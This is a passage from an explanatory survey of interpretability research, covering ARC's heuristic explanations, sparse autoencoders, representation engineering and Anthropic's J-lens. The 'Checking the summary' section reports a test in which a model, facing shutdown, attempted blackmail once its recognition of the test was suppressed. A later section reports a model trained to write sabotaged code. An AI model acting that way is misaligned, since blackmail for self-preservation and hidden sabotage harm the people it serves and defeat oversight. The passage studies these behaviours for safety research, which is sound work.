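The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded the work on compact proofs, doesn't think proofs will ever work for large networks. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* compares the problem to the digits of pi. Nobody has proved that a tenth of them are zeros, because it is very hard to prove that there is no pattern. But treating the digits as random gives an estimate of a tenth, which is surely the sensible guess.

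ARC wants to reason about networks in the same way. A heuristic explanation starts from the assumption that things are unrelated, and each relationship someone points out changes the estimate. Interpretability researchers already do this informally. When they say that one neuron in a vision model detects curves because it receives signals from an earlier curve detector, they assume that no other neuron cancels those signals. A proof would have to rule out such cancellation. For the models that pick the largest number, ARC's heuristic explanation gives estimates much closer to the true accuracy than the proofs do, though without any guarantee.

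Without a proof, researchers need another way to tell a good explanation from a bad one. ARC proposes surprise accounting, which adds up two quantities in bits:

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise given the explanation

The surprise of the explanation counts the facts it relies on that could have turned out otherwise. The surprise given the explanation measures how unlikely the model's behaviour still is for someone who knows those facts.

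ARC's example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight true/false inputs. Its top and bottom halves each use all eight inputs, and a final OR gate combines their outputs. The gates look random, but the circuit outputs TRUE for all 256 possible inputs. For someone with no explanation, each output is as surprising as a coin landing heads, which is one bit, so the total surprise is 256 bits.

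| Explanation | Its own surprise | Surprise left over | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The last gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| The NOT gates also follow a pattern | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| The AND and OR gates do too | 23 | 0 | 23 |

An OR gate with random inputs outputs TRUE three quarters of the time, so noticing that the final gate is an OR uses one bit and saves almost 150. Noticing the pattern of NOT gates uses 15 bits and saves hardly more than that. But it prepares for the last step, which is to notice that the bottom half has an OR gate wherever the top half has an AND gate, and vice versa. Together these patterns make the bottom half output the opposite of the top half. One of the two halves therefore always outputs TRUE, so the final gate does too.

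The sum resembles the two-part code but measures something different. The shortest message that conveys the 256 outputs is "always TRUE", which gives no reason why this circuit behaves that way. Surprise accounting also provides a rule for when to stop looking for a better explanation. ARC compares the total with the amount of selection that went into producing the behaviour, and if the two match, there is no reason to expect a better explanation. When a model has only memorised facts, a lookup table can pass this test, so the table of a million answers would count as a full explanation even though it is 2.5 megabytes long.

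### Competing with random sampling

Since 2025, ARC has mostly used a more practical test: whether an explanation can beat random sampling using the same amount of computation. The easiest way to estimate how often a model does something is to run it many times and count. The average squared error is the variance of the output divided by the number of runs. With 10,000 runs, the estimate of a rate near 50 percent is typically off by about half a percentage point.

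Sampling is impractical for estimating the probability of very rare events. In an example from ARC's *Competing with sampling*, a catastrophe happens only if three unrelated conditions all hold, each with a probability of one in a million. The catastrophe has a probability of 10^−18, so it would take around 10^18 samples to see it once. Someone who knew about the three conditions could estimate each probability separately and multiply them, which would take about three million samples.

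ARC conjectures that for every type of network there is a method that uses an explanation and does at least as well as sampling for the same amount of computing. The explanation can be at most about as long as the network's weights. The method also has to be "mechanistic", which ARC doesn't define exactly. Roughly, it can't assume that inputs it hasn't examined resemble those it has. Suppose a network has about a million possible inputs, and an explanation of its structure suggests an average output of 0, but the network outputs 1 on a hundred inputs chosen at random. A sampler would conclude that the average is 1. A mechanistic method would estimate 0.0001, because it has learned about only those hundred inputs. It would keep assuming that the rest average 0 until it was given a reason why they should also produce 1.

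An obvious way to cheat is to write the answer into the explanation, so ARC's conjecture requires one explanation to work for many randomly chosen questions about the network. The stricter version also requires that finding the explanation take no more computing than training the network did.

People don't have to be able to read these explanations. ARC expects them to be in a formal language, possibly as large and incomprehensible as the network, and wants an algorithm to read them. This approach gives up on explanations short enough for people to understand and requires only that an explanation establish something.

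In 2025 ARC reported a method that competes with sampling for networks with random weights. It starts with the averages and correlations of the inputs and calculates how they change layer by layer up to the output, without running the network on particular inputs. In a 2026 update, an ARC researcher describes the method as more efficient than sampling. ARC has since started a public contest to improve on its methods for these networks.

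Networks with random weights haven't learned anything, though, so they are the case where assuming no relationships should work best. Trained networks are much harder. ARC reported partial progress on two-layer networks in which only the second layer is trained. According to the 2026 update, ARC doesn't yet fully understand any non-trivial case of learned structure, and continued failure on simple examples would be "a huge red flag".

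### Four hundred and thirty-two weights

In January 2026 ARC published a set of trained networks with 8 to 1,408 weights, as a challenge to anyone who hopes to understand language models completely. ARC's *AlgZoo* discusses three of them in detail. Each takes a sequence of numbers and outputs the position of the second largest.

The smallest network has 10 weights and takes two numbers as input. Its output depends on them in a simple way within each of a few regions, so ARC could check the regions one by one. The explanation has about 40 bits of surprise. Fourteen come from the signs and sizes of the weights, four from comparisons between pairs of numbers, and 22 from two pairs that are equal to within about one part in 2,000. ARC used the explanation to calculate that the network makes about one mistake in 13,000, very close to the measured rate, and to write down a different network that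 makes no mistakes.

The next network has 32 weights, reads three numbers and is right 98.5 percent of the time. ARC thinks it more or less understands this one. The third has 432 weights, reads ten numbers and is right 95.3 percent of the time. ARC has failed to explain it despite a lot of work.

ARC understands five of the network's 16 neurons. One stores the largest number so far, leaving out the most recent, and another stores how much the most recent number raised the maximum. ARC used this idea to build a larger network by hand that gets 99 percent right. But most of the other 11 neurons have too many connections to separate, and ARC hasn't found a way to deal with the errors in its approximate account of the first five. Checking every region doesn't work either, because the number of regions grows exponentially with the length of the calculation, and the surprise of such an explanation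 would far exceed the number of bits in the weights.

This network is hard to understand for reasons other than its size, since anyone can read its 432 numbers in two minutes. Running it on 10,000 random sequences gives its accuracy to within about 0.2 percentage points. As of January 2026, nobody at ARC could estimate the accuracy equally well from the weights with the same amount of computing, and ARC wrote that doing so would be a major breakthrough.

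### The distance to a language model

The main objection to this approach is that no one has applied it to a large model. The compact proofs concern networks with at most a few hundred thousand weights, and the largest trained network that ARC thinks it more or less fully understands has 32 weights. ARC has tried related ideas on small language models with one to four layers. In *Low probability estimation*, a talk about that work, Jacob Hilton of ARC compared ways of estimating the probability of very rare outputs. The best methods that used only inputs and outputs did better than those that used the model's internals.

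ARC's reply is that researchers have to start with small networks. Language models can easily find the second-largest number in a list, so ARC argues that understanding them completely requires first being able to understand networks that do only this. It thinks the field has put too little effort into fully understanding slightly complicated models, compared with partly understanding enormously complicated ones. ARC sees its own analysis of the small networks as a warm-up, since it ultimately wants algorithms to do this analysis. Its executive director calls the research "an ambitious bet" in *Returning to ARC*.

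This is a good reason to study small networks, but it isn't evidence that the methods will scale. If anything, the 432-weight network suggests that they won't without a new idea. Compounding errors are a known obstacle for compact proofs. Heuristic explanations were designed to avoid this problem, but their clearest successes so far are on untrained networks.

The claim is also harder to state for language models. There is no agreed mathematical definition of "It will not cause a catastrophe", as there is for "It picks the largest of four numbers", where researchers can also calculate the true accuracy to see how much a proof has lost. The 2026 update by a researcher at ARC describes what to aim for as the most neglected part of the programme. The claim also depends on what people will ask the model. Analysing the weights can't show how many users want help with homework or advice about relationships,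 so ARC accepts that this has to come from samples of real conversations. It regards sampling as safe there because the users, unlike the model, haven't been through a training process that could have taught them to look harmless.

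## The case for partial accounts and machine readers

ARC still wants a complete explanation of a model, even if only an algorithm can read it. Many other researchers no longer seek a complete explanation and want only enough for a particular purpose, such as knowing whether a chatbot is lying. Some would keep the long explanation but have another AI system read it and answer people's questions.

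### Directions for whole traits

Meteorologists forecast the weather without tracing every molecule in the atmosphere. Hendrycks and Hiscott argue in AI Frontiers that people should study AI models in the same top-down way, starting from high-level properties instead of neurons and circuits. They recommend representation engineering, which looks for patterns across many neurons that correspond to a trait such as honesty.

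A simple way to find such a pattern is to give the model many prompts that lead it to answer honestly and similar ones that lead it to lie, then average the activations for each group. Subtracting the average for lies from the average for honest answers gives a direction for honesty. Suppose three neurons average 0.9, 0.2 and 0.4 for honest answers and 0.3, 0.2 and 0.8 for lies. The direction is then 0.6, 0 and −0.4. To score a new answer, researchers multiply each of its activations by the matching number and add up the results. Activations of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.5 give a score of 0.28. This is closer to the honest average's score of 0.38 than to the dishonest average's −0.14, so the new answer looks honest. Researchers can also add the direction to the activations as the model runs, to push it towards honesty. Hendrycks and his co-workers have used representation engineering to make models more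 honest and harder to attack, and to make them unlearn knowledge with dangerous uses.

This reduces the explanation to one number per answer, and nobody has to know how the model produced the answer. But the method can only measure a trait that someone has thought of, and its results depend on the examples they choose. If the lies in the examples were all shorter than the honest answers, the direction might measure length rather than honesty.

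### Judging methods by their uses

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team published a comparison of this kind of direction with sparse autoencoders (SAEs). They reasoned that if SAEs would ever help with ambitious goals, such as detecting deception, SAEs should already make something new possible. They chose the task of detecting whether a chatbot's user wanted help with something harmful, even if the prompt disguised it.

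They trained on 4,046 prompts and tested on 3,850 from other sources, with disguises that hadn't appeared in training. Some of the prompts only looked harmful, such as a request to repeat a dangerous question in capital letters. They compared a linear probe with a probe that could use only a few SAE features. The linear probe scores activations in the same way as the honesty direction, but uses whatever numbers best separate the training examples. The researchers expected the SAE probe to do better on unfamiliar prompts, because a probe limited to a few meaningful features should be less likely to rely on accidental patterns in the training data.

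The researchers scored each probe by the probability that it would rank a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one. The linear probe scored 1.0 on the training prompts and 0.999 on unfamiliar ones. No single SAE feature could separate harmful from harmless prompts, even in the training set. About 20 features together could, and they also worked on new prompts of the same kind, but they did clearly worse on unfamiliar ones. Giving the SAEs extra training on chat conversations closed only about half the gap.

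Smith and colleagues also trained a linear probe on the SAE's version of the activations, which leaves out the reconstruction error. On unfamiliar prompts it scored 0.048 lower than the probe on the original activations, or 0.039 lower with the extra training. On familiar prompts the gap was less than 0.003. The reconstruction error therefore seems to contain information that helps recognise harmful intent in new forms.

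The researchers don't know why the SAEs lost. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, or the SAEs may have missed some of the concepts that matter. The researchers are also less sure now that even a perfect SAE would do better. The SAEs did help reveal a fault in the data. One of the best features for separating the prompts responded to question marks, which showed that only the harmless examples contained questions. Correcting this probably improved the linear probe too. However, in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found they could detect such faults about as well with simple methods. Their post *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* also reports that SAE probes don't consistently beat simpler ones in difficult conditions.

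The DeepMind team made SAE research a lower priority after these results. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes a wider change, from ambitious reverse-engineering to working directly on problems that matter for the safe arrival of artificial general intelligence. The team now measures its progress on proxy tasks, objective tests that stand in for those problems. According to Wiblin, who interviewed team member Neel Nanda, Nanda thinks the field's most ambitious vision is probably dead because he sees no path to a deep and reliable understanding of what AI systems are thinking.

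The comparison is a good reason to use a linear probe when people know what they are looking for and have labelled examples of it. They can't use a probe to find a problem they haven't thought of. Smith and colleagues still expect SAEs to be useful for exploring mysterious behaviour, where nobody can prepare the examples beforehand.

### A few dozen words at a time

In July 2026, Anthropic described a part of its models that people can read without first choosing a topic. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduces the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which finds a direction in a model's activations for each word or word fragment in the model's vocabulary.

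If researchers slightly change the activations at one layer, the activations at the last layer also change, both for the current word and for later ones. The Jacobian is a table of these effects. In any one text, the effects depend on what the text is about, so the researchers average them over a thousand texts. They then calculate

scores = W × norm(J × h)

Here h stands for the activations at the chosen layer and J is the average table. W is the model's final step, which turns the last layer's activations into a score for each word, and norm is the rescaling the model normally does before that step. The top-scoring words are those that these activations would generally make the model more likely to say, now or later.

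For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens shows "spider" in the model's middle layers, although the word is in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", the model answered 6 instead of 8. On 50 questions with an unstated step like this, swaps produced the intended answer 70 percent of the time in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 54 percent in the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

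About 25 of the directions are typically active at once in the middle layers. They account for at most 10 percent of the variance in the activations, but variance doesn't measure how much they affect the model's output. To test their importance, the researchers took 90 questions with an unspoken step and found the model's representation of that step without using the lens. They then split each representation into a part made up of 25 J-lens directions and a remainder. For this kind of reasoning, the readable J-lens part had most of the effect on the answer, even though it had only 10 to 15 percent of the variance. Swapping it gave the intended answer on 61 percent of the questions. Swapping the remainder did so on 28 percent, and on 6 percent when the researchers held the relevant J-lens directions fixed.

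When the researchers removed the ten most active directions at every word, across a wide range of layers, the model's accuracy on multi-step questions fell almost to zero. But the model could still answer multiple-choice questions, judge whether a text was positive or negative, and find facts in a passage about as well as before.

The model can even use the same information with and without the readable part. To continue a passage with line breaks in the right places, it has to track the length of the lines, but no numbers appear in the lens while it does so. Numbers do appear when someone asks for the length of a line. In one example the model answered 46, and replacing the lens's numbers in the forties with numbers in the sixties changed the answer to 65 but didn't move the line breaks.

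The lens also has directions only for single words or parts of words, so a concept like "prompt injection" (an attack that hides instructions in text the model reads) appears as two separate words. A list containing "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't show how the three are related. Some lists make no sense to the researchers, and most readings from the first third of the layers are noise. The paper warns that a harmful behaviour could become so well practised that it bypasses the readable part, so monitoring that part isn't enough to make a model safe.

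Most of the evidence comes from Anthropic's study of its own models, whose weights are not public. Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model, which is a useful but limited check on the method.

The lists are short partly because the lens itself is large. If a layer has 10,000 activations, J has 100 million entries, and an explanation that had to stand alone would have to include them all. The lists also take a long time to read. With 25 words listed for each word of a 500-word answer, one layer takes 50 minutes. The lens works well in about 14 of the 25 layers the researchers sampled, and reading the lists for those would take almost 12 hours. The paper suggests using the lens to flag conversations for people to review, which would leave most of the reading to a machine.

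### Labels written by machines

Amodei gives a figure of 30 million features for one model. If each had a 20-word description, the full-time reader from the earlier sections would need 20 years to read them all. Someone would also have to write the descriptions, so researchers use a language model to do that.

Smith and colleagues describe the usual procedure. They show the language model passages in which a feature is active to different degrees, along with some in which it is off, and ask what the feature responds to. To test the resulting label, they show the model new passages and ask it to estimate from the label how active the feature is in each one. The label's score is the Spearman correlation between the estimated and actual values, which depends only on how they rank the passages. If five passages really rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and the estimates rank them 2, 1, 3, 5, 4, the squared differences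 add up to 4 and the score is

1 − (6 × 4) / (5 × 24) = 0.8

A perfect ranking scores 1, and random guesses score about 0 on average.

A high average score can be misleading. Suppose a dictionary has 96,000 features that each respond to a particular pair of words. Each is active once in 100,000 words and has a label that scores 0.9. Another 4,000 features are active half the time, and their labels score only 0.1. The average score is 0.87, although almost every feature active in any passage is poorly labeled. Smith and colleagues recommend also calculating an average weighted by how often each feature is active, which is 0.10 in this example. The weighted average better reflects how well the labels explain ordinary text, but it gives almost no weight to a rare and dangerous feature.

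A label can also predict when a feature or neuron is active without explaining what it does. In *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, a written discussion between researchers, one participant says that a neuron active on French text might detect French, or might do something inexplicable that is needed only in French. Models can have several of these neurons, and the participant doubts that they all do the same thing. Labels may also depend on which texts people used to choose them. Hendrycks and Hiscott cite a 2021 study of BERT, an early language model, in which the sentences that most activated one neuron had a clear theme. The theme disappeared when the researchers used a different collection of sentences.

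### Descriptions in sentences

Other methods have a model describe activations directly, without a dictionary of features. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* mentions three. Researchers can insert activations from one text into a prompt that asks the model to explain them. They can train a model to answer questions about activations, using examples where they know the answers. They can also train a natural-language autoencoder, in which one network describes the activations in words and another learns to reconstruct them from the description.

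These methods can express relationships that the J-lens can't, such as who is deceiving whom. According to the paper, they take much more compute to run and are more likely to confabulate, producing plausible descriptions with no basis in the activations.

A natural-language autoencoder has a built-in test, because the reconstruction will be poor if the description leaves out too much. But a good reconstruction doesn't guarantee a good description. At two bytes each, 10,000 activations take 160,000 bits, while a 100-word description contains about 600 bits at Zheng and Meister's rate of one bit per character. The second network, which reconstructs the activations, has to supply the rest from what it learned in training. The two networks could also develop a private code, in which a word helps the reconstruction but doesn't mean what a human reader would think.

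Anthropic's paper includes a test of how well a model can describe its own activations. The researchers told the model that they might have inserted a thought into its activations and asked what it noticed. When they added the J-lens direction for "lightning" while the model was reading the question, it reported lightning. In one version of the test, it named the inserted concept 54 percent of the time. That is far better than chance, since the thought could be about almost anything, but any single report still needs checking.

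The researchers also tested the model without inserting anything. They started its reply for it, with a claim that it had noticed a thought, and the most likely next word was "elephant". The lens showed that "elephant" was already active while the model read the question. So the answer had some basis in the activations, but anyone who believed the whole reply would have been wrong about where the thought came from.

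### What a partial account can miss

People who use a partial explanation have to decide how complete it needs to be. *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* discusses this using GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, two older OpenAI models. It measures an explanation by how much of a model's performance it preserves, relative to a crude baseline. On this scale, even GPT-2 Small, a much weaker model, achieves most of GPT-4's performance, because much of that performance comes from basic grammar and common phrases.

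One participant estimates that an explanation preserving less than 98 percent of GPT-4's performance would perform no better than GPT-3.5. An explanation that preserved 90 percent might therefore cover only abilities that weaker models already had, and omit whatever made GPT-4 more dangerous. The participant roughly calculates that about 99 percent is necessary. Hendrycks and Hiscott raise the same worry about rare cases, but it also applies to their own approach, since a direction for honesty can miss an unusual kind of lie.

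Another participant replies that the gist of a mechanism can be enough. The important differences between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 may lie in a few places where one is right and the other is wrong, so explaining those places well could be useful even if the explanation covered little else. This is reasonable when people know where to look. The same participant is pessimistic about proving a model safe by listing all its features, because the list might have to include 99.9 percent of them.

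The discussion also suggests that the gist can leave out much of the full mechanism. Some components of a model continue repeated phrases, as in the Harry Potter example. Participants estimate that a simple program for doing this would reproduce only 10 to 20 percent of what those components contribute to the model's performance.

### Checking the summary

If a machine reads the long explanation, people have to trust its summary or check it, and the machine may be a language model that nobody fully understands. Defenders can reply that checking an answer is often much easier than finding it. Finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,051 may take dozens of attempts, but checking 83 and 97 takes one multiplication. Similarly, it may take a long search to find that a model represents a spider internally, but researchers can test the claim by replacing that representation with one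 for an ant and running the model again.

The J-lens paper applied this kind of test to a more serious question. In one scenario, Claude Sonnet 4.5 works as an email assistant and learns that an executive who plans to shut it down is having an affair. The model never attempted blackmail in 180 runs. But the lens showed the words "fake" and "fictional" as it read the emails, which suggested that it behaved well partly because it had recognised a test. When the researchers removed the directions for these and similar words, the model attempted blackmail in 13 of another 180 runs, or 7 percent. In most of the other runs, it still declined on ethical grounds, so recognising the test was only part of the reason it had behaved well.

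A claim that something is absent from a model is much harder to check than a claim that something is present. Researchers can test "the model is thinking of a spider" by changing the corresponding direction in the model's activations, but "the model has no plan to deceive anyone" could be false because of something the summary leaves out. Running the model on more examples helps only with fairly common failures, as ARC's example of a rare catastrophe illustrates.

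Researchers can estimate how much a machine reader misses by planting faults and counting how many it finds. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes a model that researchers trained in a way that led it to write subtly sabotaged code. Even on ordinary coding requests where the model's output looked unremarkable, the lens showed "secretly" and "fraud" at the start of its reply, but showed nothing similar for an unmodified model. If a reader found 90 of 100 planted faults, people could expect it to miss about a tenth of similar ones. The estimate would be less reliable for faults that arose on their own in training, because those might be harder to find than the ones researchers think to plant.

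## Whether the pieces found in models are separate and stable

If a model consists of semi-independent pieces, a good method for finding them should return the same pieces on every run. The pieces shouldn't be mixtures of smaller ones, and each should have much the same effect regardless of which others are active. Researchers have tested these predictions mainly on sparse autoencoders (SAEs).

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete (it leaves nothing out) and atomic (none of its units can be divided further). If a model's features were canonical, two laboratories studying it would arrive at the same list and could check each other's work.

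### Different random starts

An SAE starts with random weights. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two SAEs on one layer of a Pythia model with 160 million weights. Each SAE had 32,768 features, and both saw the same eight billion tokens in the same order, so only their starting weights differed. They then paired the features of one SAE with those of the other to make the average overlap between their directions as high as possible, and counted a pair as shared if its overlap was at least 0.7 (identical directions have an overlap of 1). Only 42 percent of the features were shared. For SAEs with 131,000 features trained on Llama 3 8B, a larger model from Meta, 30 percent were shared.

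Many of the unshared features made sense. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label predicted well where it would be active. The feature matched to it in the other SAE responded to characters inside longer words. Someone who had trained only the second SAE would probably not have found the first feature. Training more SAEs reduced the share of unshared features, but slowly. With nine SAEs, about 35 percent of each one's features still appeared in none of the other eight.

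Anthropic had found more agreement between its two one-layer models, but its dictionaries were much smaller, and Paulo and Belrose found that agreement falls as dictionaries grow. Agreement also depends on the type of SAE. Paulo and Belrose mostly used TopK SAEs, which keep only a fixed number of the strongest features for each token. An older design, which penalises the total strength of the active features, gave more stable results.

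In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) studied which features fail to reappear from one SAE to another. They trained 96 TopK SAEs, each with 16,384 features, on one layer of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75 percent of the other SAEs. About 52 percent of features reappeared in at least 95 percent of runs, and 10 percent reappeared in at most 5 percent.

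The features that almost never reappeared were active on 0.18 percent of tokens, compared with 0.44 percent for the stable ones, and their labels were more often about fragments of words. Switching off these unstable features harmed GPT-2's predictions much less than switching off stable ones, even though the researchers switched off four times as many to allow for their weaker activity.

More training didn't solve the problem, since about 8 percent of features were still unstable after 10 billion tokens. The older design had almost no unstable features, but it captured only 83 percent of the variation in the activations, compared with 89 percent for a TopK SAE with a similar number of active features. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled features from many runs and built a new SAE from those that recurred most. The new SAE was more stable and reconstructed the activations about as well.

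This is better for the piecewise view than the 30 percent figure suggests, because the features that contribute most tend to reappear. But GPT-2 is tiny by current standards, and Llama 3 8B, the largest model Paulo and Belrose tested, had the least agreement. A dangerous exception would also be among the rare features, which are less likely to reappear.

### Features that split and merge

In 2023, Anthropic noticed that a feature can split into several when the dictionary of features is larger. One feature for base64, a way of writing computer data as text, became three, including one for letters and one for digits. This needn't be a problem, because a reader can choose a short list of broad features or a longer list of specific ones.

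Leask and colleagues found that larger SAEs capture information that smaller ones miss, as well as adding detail. They trained eight SAEs on GPT-2, with between 768 and 98,304 features. They then added features from a larger SAE to a smaller one, one at a time, and measured the reconstruction error. A fall in error meant that the smaller SAE had lacked the information, while a rise meant that it already had the information and was now counting it twice. Of the 1,536 features in the second-smallest SAE, 657 had no close match in the smallest, including one that responded to the phrase "make sure".

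Some features in the larger SAEs were combinations of features in the smaller ones. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes. An SAE with six features can represent a blue square with two active features, "blue" and "square". With nine features, it can have one for each combination, so only "blue square" is active. SAE training rewards having few active features, so it favours the nine combined features.

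Using one feature for each combination of colour and shape shortens the list of active features but doesn't reduce the information it carries. If a reader knows that every object has one of three colours and one of three shapes, choosing among the nine combinations takes log₂ 9, or about 3.2 bits, and choosing a colour and then a shape takes 2 × log₂ 3, which is the same. But the dictionary can become far longer. With 100 colours and 100 shapes, it needs 200 entries if colours and shapes are listed separately and 10,000 if every combination is listed. At 20 words per entry, the first takes 16 minutes to read and the second more than 13 hours.

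Leask and colleagues tested how common such combinations are by training a second SAE on the feature directions from a 49,152-feature dictionary. The second SAE represented each feature as a sum of about four of its own 2,304 units. It split a feature for Albert Einstein into units for scientists, famous people, space, German things, electricity and words starting with a capital E. A language model given only the labels of a feature's units picked the right feature from five options 73 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for guessing.

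These sums were only approximate, accounting for 55 percent of the variation in the features' directions. They also don't show which level GPT-2 uses. If its later layers respond to Einstein as a whole, one entry for him may be the right unit, even though its direction resembles a sum of others. Leask and colleagues studied only two models and none of the largest SAEs, and they aren't sure whether canonical units exist. They advise trying several dictionary sizes and using whichever suits the task.

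### General features with holes in them

Training an SAE to use few active features can also leave gaps in a feature that looks clear. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes a feature in Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, that is active on most words starting with S but not on "short", which has its own feature. The "short" feature had absorbed the information that the word starts with S. Removing this feature made the model much worse at naming the word's first letter, but removing it made no significant difference once the researchers had taken the "starts with S" direction out of it.

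Training favours this because it gives an equally good reconstruction with fewer activations. Suppose a text has 1,000 words starting with S, of which 20 are "short". If each feature in the dictionary activates wherever its label applies, "starts with S" activates 1,000 times and "short" 20 times, for a total of 1,020. If the "short" feature also includes the S direction, "starts with S" can stay off for those 20 words, and the total falls to 1,000.

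Chanin and colleagues reproduced the effect with four invented features. An SAE recovered all four when they occurred independently, but when one could occur only together with another, it merged those two in the same way. They then found absorption in every SAE they tested on real models, including hundreds made by others. It was more common in larger dictionaries and in those with fewer active features.

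*SAEBench* (2025), a set of tests for SAEs, describes a feature that is active on 95 percent of words starting with S and misses an arbitrary 5 percent. Several more specific features often fill such a gap together, so a reader may have to check many entries in the dictionary to find out whether a word starts with S. Missing a first letter is harmless, but a feature labelled "deception" could also fail to activate on one particular kind of deception that has its own entry.

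Absorption is a fault in the SAE and doesn't show that the model lacks a clean representation, since a linear probe found the first letter of "short" in the same activations. But the entries in the SAE's dictionary depend on each other more than their labels suggest, so interpreting each one separately can be misleading.

### Good labels for a network that has learned nothing

A feature with a clear label might reflect the text rather than anything the model has learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* by training SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and on versions of the same models with random weights. A language model labeled 100 features from each SAE, then used the labels to judge which words the features responded to.

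In many cases the labels for the random networks scored about as well as those for the trained ones. The difference was larger in the small models and mostly disappeared in the largest. The scores fell to near chance only in a control that replaced each word in the model's input with new random numbers every time it occurred.

In a random network without that change, "cat" always enters as the same numbers, so later activations still contain some information about it. An SAE can find a feature for "cat", and a labeller can describe it correctly, although training did not create it. The random networks lacked abstraction. Their features in later layers still responded to only one word or a few, while later-layer features in the trained models responded to a wider range of words.

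Gerasimov and colleagues ran a similar test on GPT-2 and found that nearly all the stable features disappeared when the model's weights were random, even though the labels could still score well. So if a feature reappears in a new SAE, that is better evidence that the model learned it in training than a high-scoring label is.

### Days of the week in a circle

All of these tests assume that a feature is a single direction. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, looked for features that need more than one. A place's latitude and longitude can be represented in two dimensions, but they vary more or less independently, so they can be treated as two features. Breeds of dog also divide into separate features, because a dog is normally only one breed. Engels and colleagues call a feature irreducible if it can't be divided in either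 of these ways.

Researchers grouped SAE features that pointed in similar directions and examined what each group represented. In GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, one group placed the days of the week around a circle in calendar order, and another did the same for the months. Interventions on such circles in Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B suggested that the models use them for calendar arithmetic, such as adding two days to Monday.

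An SAE can use up many entries on a circle. Since a circle is flat, two numbers are enough to locate any point on it. An SAE can only add positive amounts of its features, so it needs three directions, 120 degrees apart, with up to two active at once. But training rewards activating only one. With *m* evenly spaced directions and one active at a time, the worst error is at points halfway between two directions. As a share of the circle's radius, it is

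sin(180° / m)

The table shows how many entries this takes, along with the minimum for the surface of a sphere.

| Largest error allowed | Entries for a circle | Entries for a sphere |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 32 | At least 400 |
| 5% | 63 | At least 1,600 |
| 1% | 315 | At least 40,000 |

In a dictionary with 63 entries for one circle, each entry correctly describes a short arc, but nothing in the list shows that the arcs join up.

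Researchers call smooth shapes like these manifolds. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) cites two studies from 2025. Kantamneni and Tegmark reported that models represent numbers along a helix, and Modell and co-workers worked out a general theory of how such shapes relate to the concepts they stand for.

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, tested five types of SAE on Llama 3.1 8B, using families of concepts such as years, colours, temperatures and ages. The SAEs spread each family over many partly redundant features, when ideally a small fixed group would cover it. Most SAEs represented years with some features for the last digit, active once every ten years, and others for the decade. Bhalla and colleagues conclude that people should interpret features in groups. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective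 Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes SAEs that use whole subspaces as their units, which would make some of this grouping unnecessary.

However, the best-known circle, which represents the days of the week, may not be continuous. Engels and colleagues reported that an early time of day moves the representation of a day towards the day before, and a late time moves it towards the day after. If so, a point between Monday and Tuesday might mean Monday night. In October 2026, Gupta and colleagues tested this on three models and reported detailed results for Llama 3.1 8B. They moved the activations in an early layer steadily around the circle and measured the effect on later layers and on the output. Both changed very little near each day, but a lot over a short distance between days.

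Time of day shifted the representation of the day of the week in the expected direction, but by at most 6 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Adding "very rainy" shifted it about as much. Moving the representation halfway to the next day hardly changed the hour the model predicted for a train, whereas moving it in a direction outside the circle changed the prediction by one or two hours. In nearly 33,000 excerpts of web text, the activations clustered around the seven days, with none in the gaps between them.

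If the days of the week are seven separate states, seven entries describe them well and 63 are unnecessary. This supports the piecewise view, but seven unconnected entries would still leave out the order of the days, which the models seem to use for calendar sums. It isn't clear how widely this result applies. Temperature and age have no natural gaps, and Bhalla and colleagues found that moving between points on their manifolds changed the output smoothly. Gupta and colleagues also saw smoother changes when they intervened in a layer close to the output, so the choice of layer may explain part of the disagreement.

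### What the dictionary leaves out

Some researchers call an SAE's reconstruction error its dark matter. Part of this error has structure rather than being noise, so an explanation that leaves it out is incomplete.

Some of the error comes from missing features. GPT-2's smallest dictionary had no feature for "make sure", but a larger one did. Where that feature was active, the smaller dictionary's error rose from 2.70 to 3.29, while the larger one's rose only half as much. Adding features can fix such errors, but with diminishing returns. Doubling the number of features from 768 to 1,536 cut the average error by 18 percent, while doubling it from 49,152 to 98,304 cut it by only 6 percent.

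Other errors may remain however long the dictionary gets. Chanin and colleagues cite a finding by Engels and co-workers that some of the error cannot be broken down linearly, as a sum of directions. Curved shapes are one possible cause. If an SAE covers a circle with seven evenly spaced entries and activates one at a time, a point halfway between two neighboring entries leaves an error of 43 percent of the radius. That error depends on where the point lies, so it contains information about the concept. This would fit Smith and colleagues' finding that a probe for harmful requests did worse on unfamiliar prompts when the reconstruction error was left out.

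### How much the pieces interact

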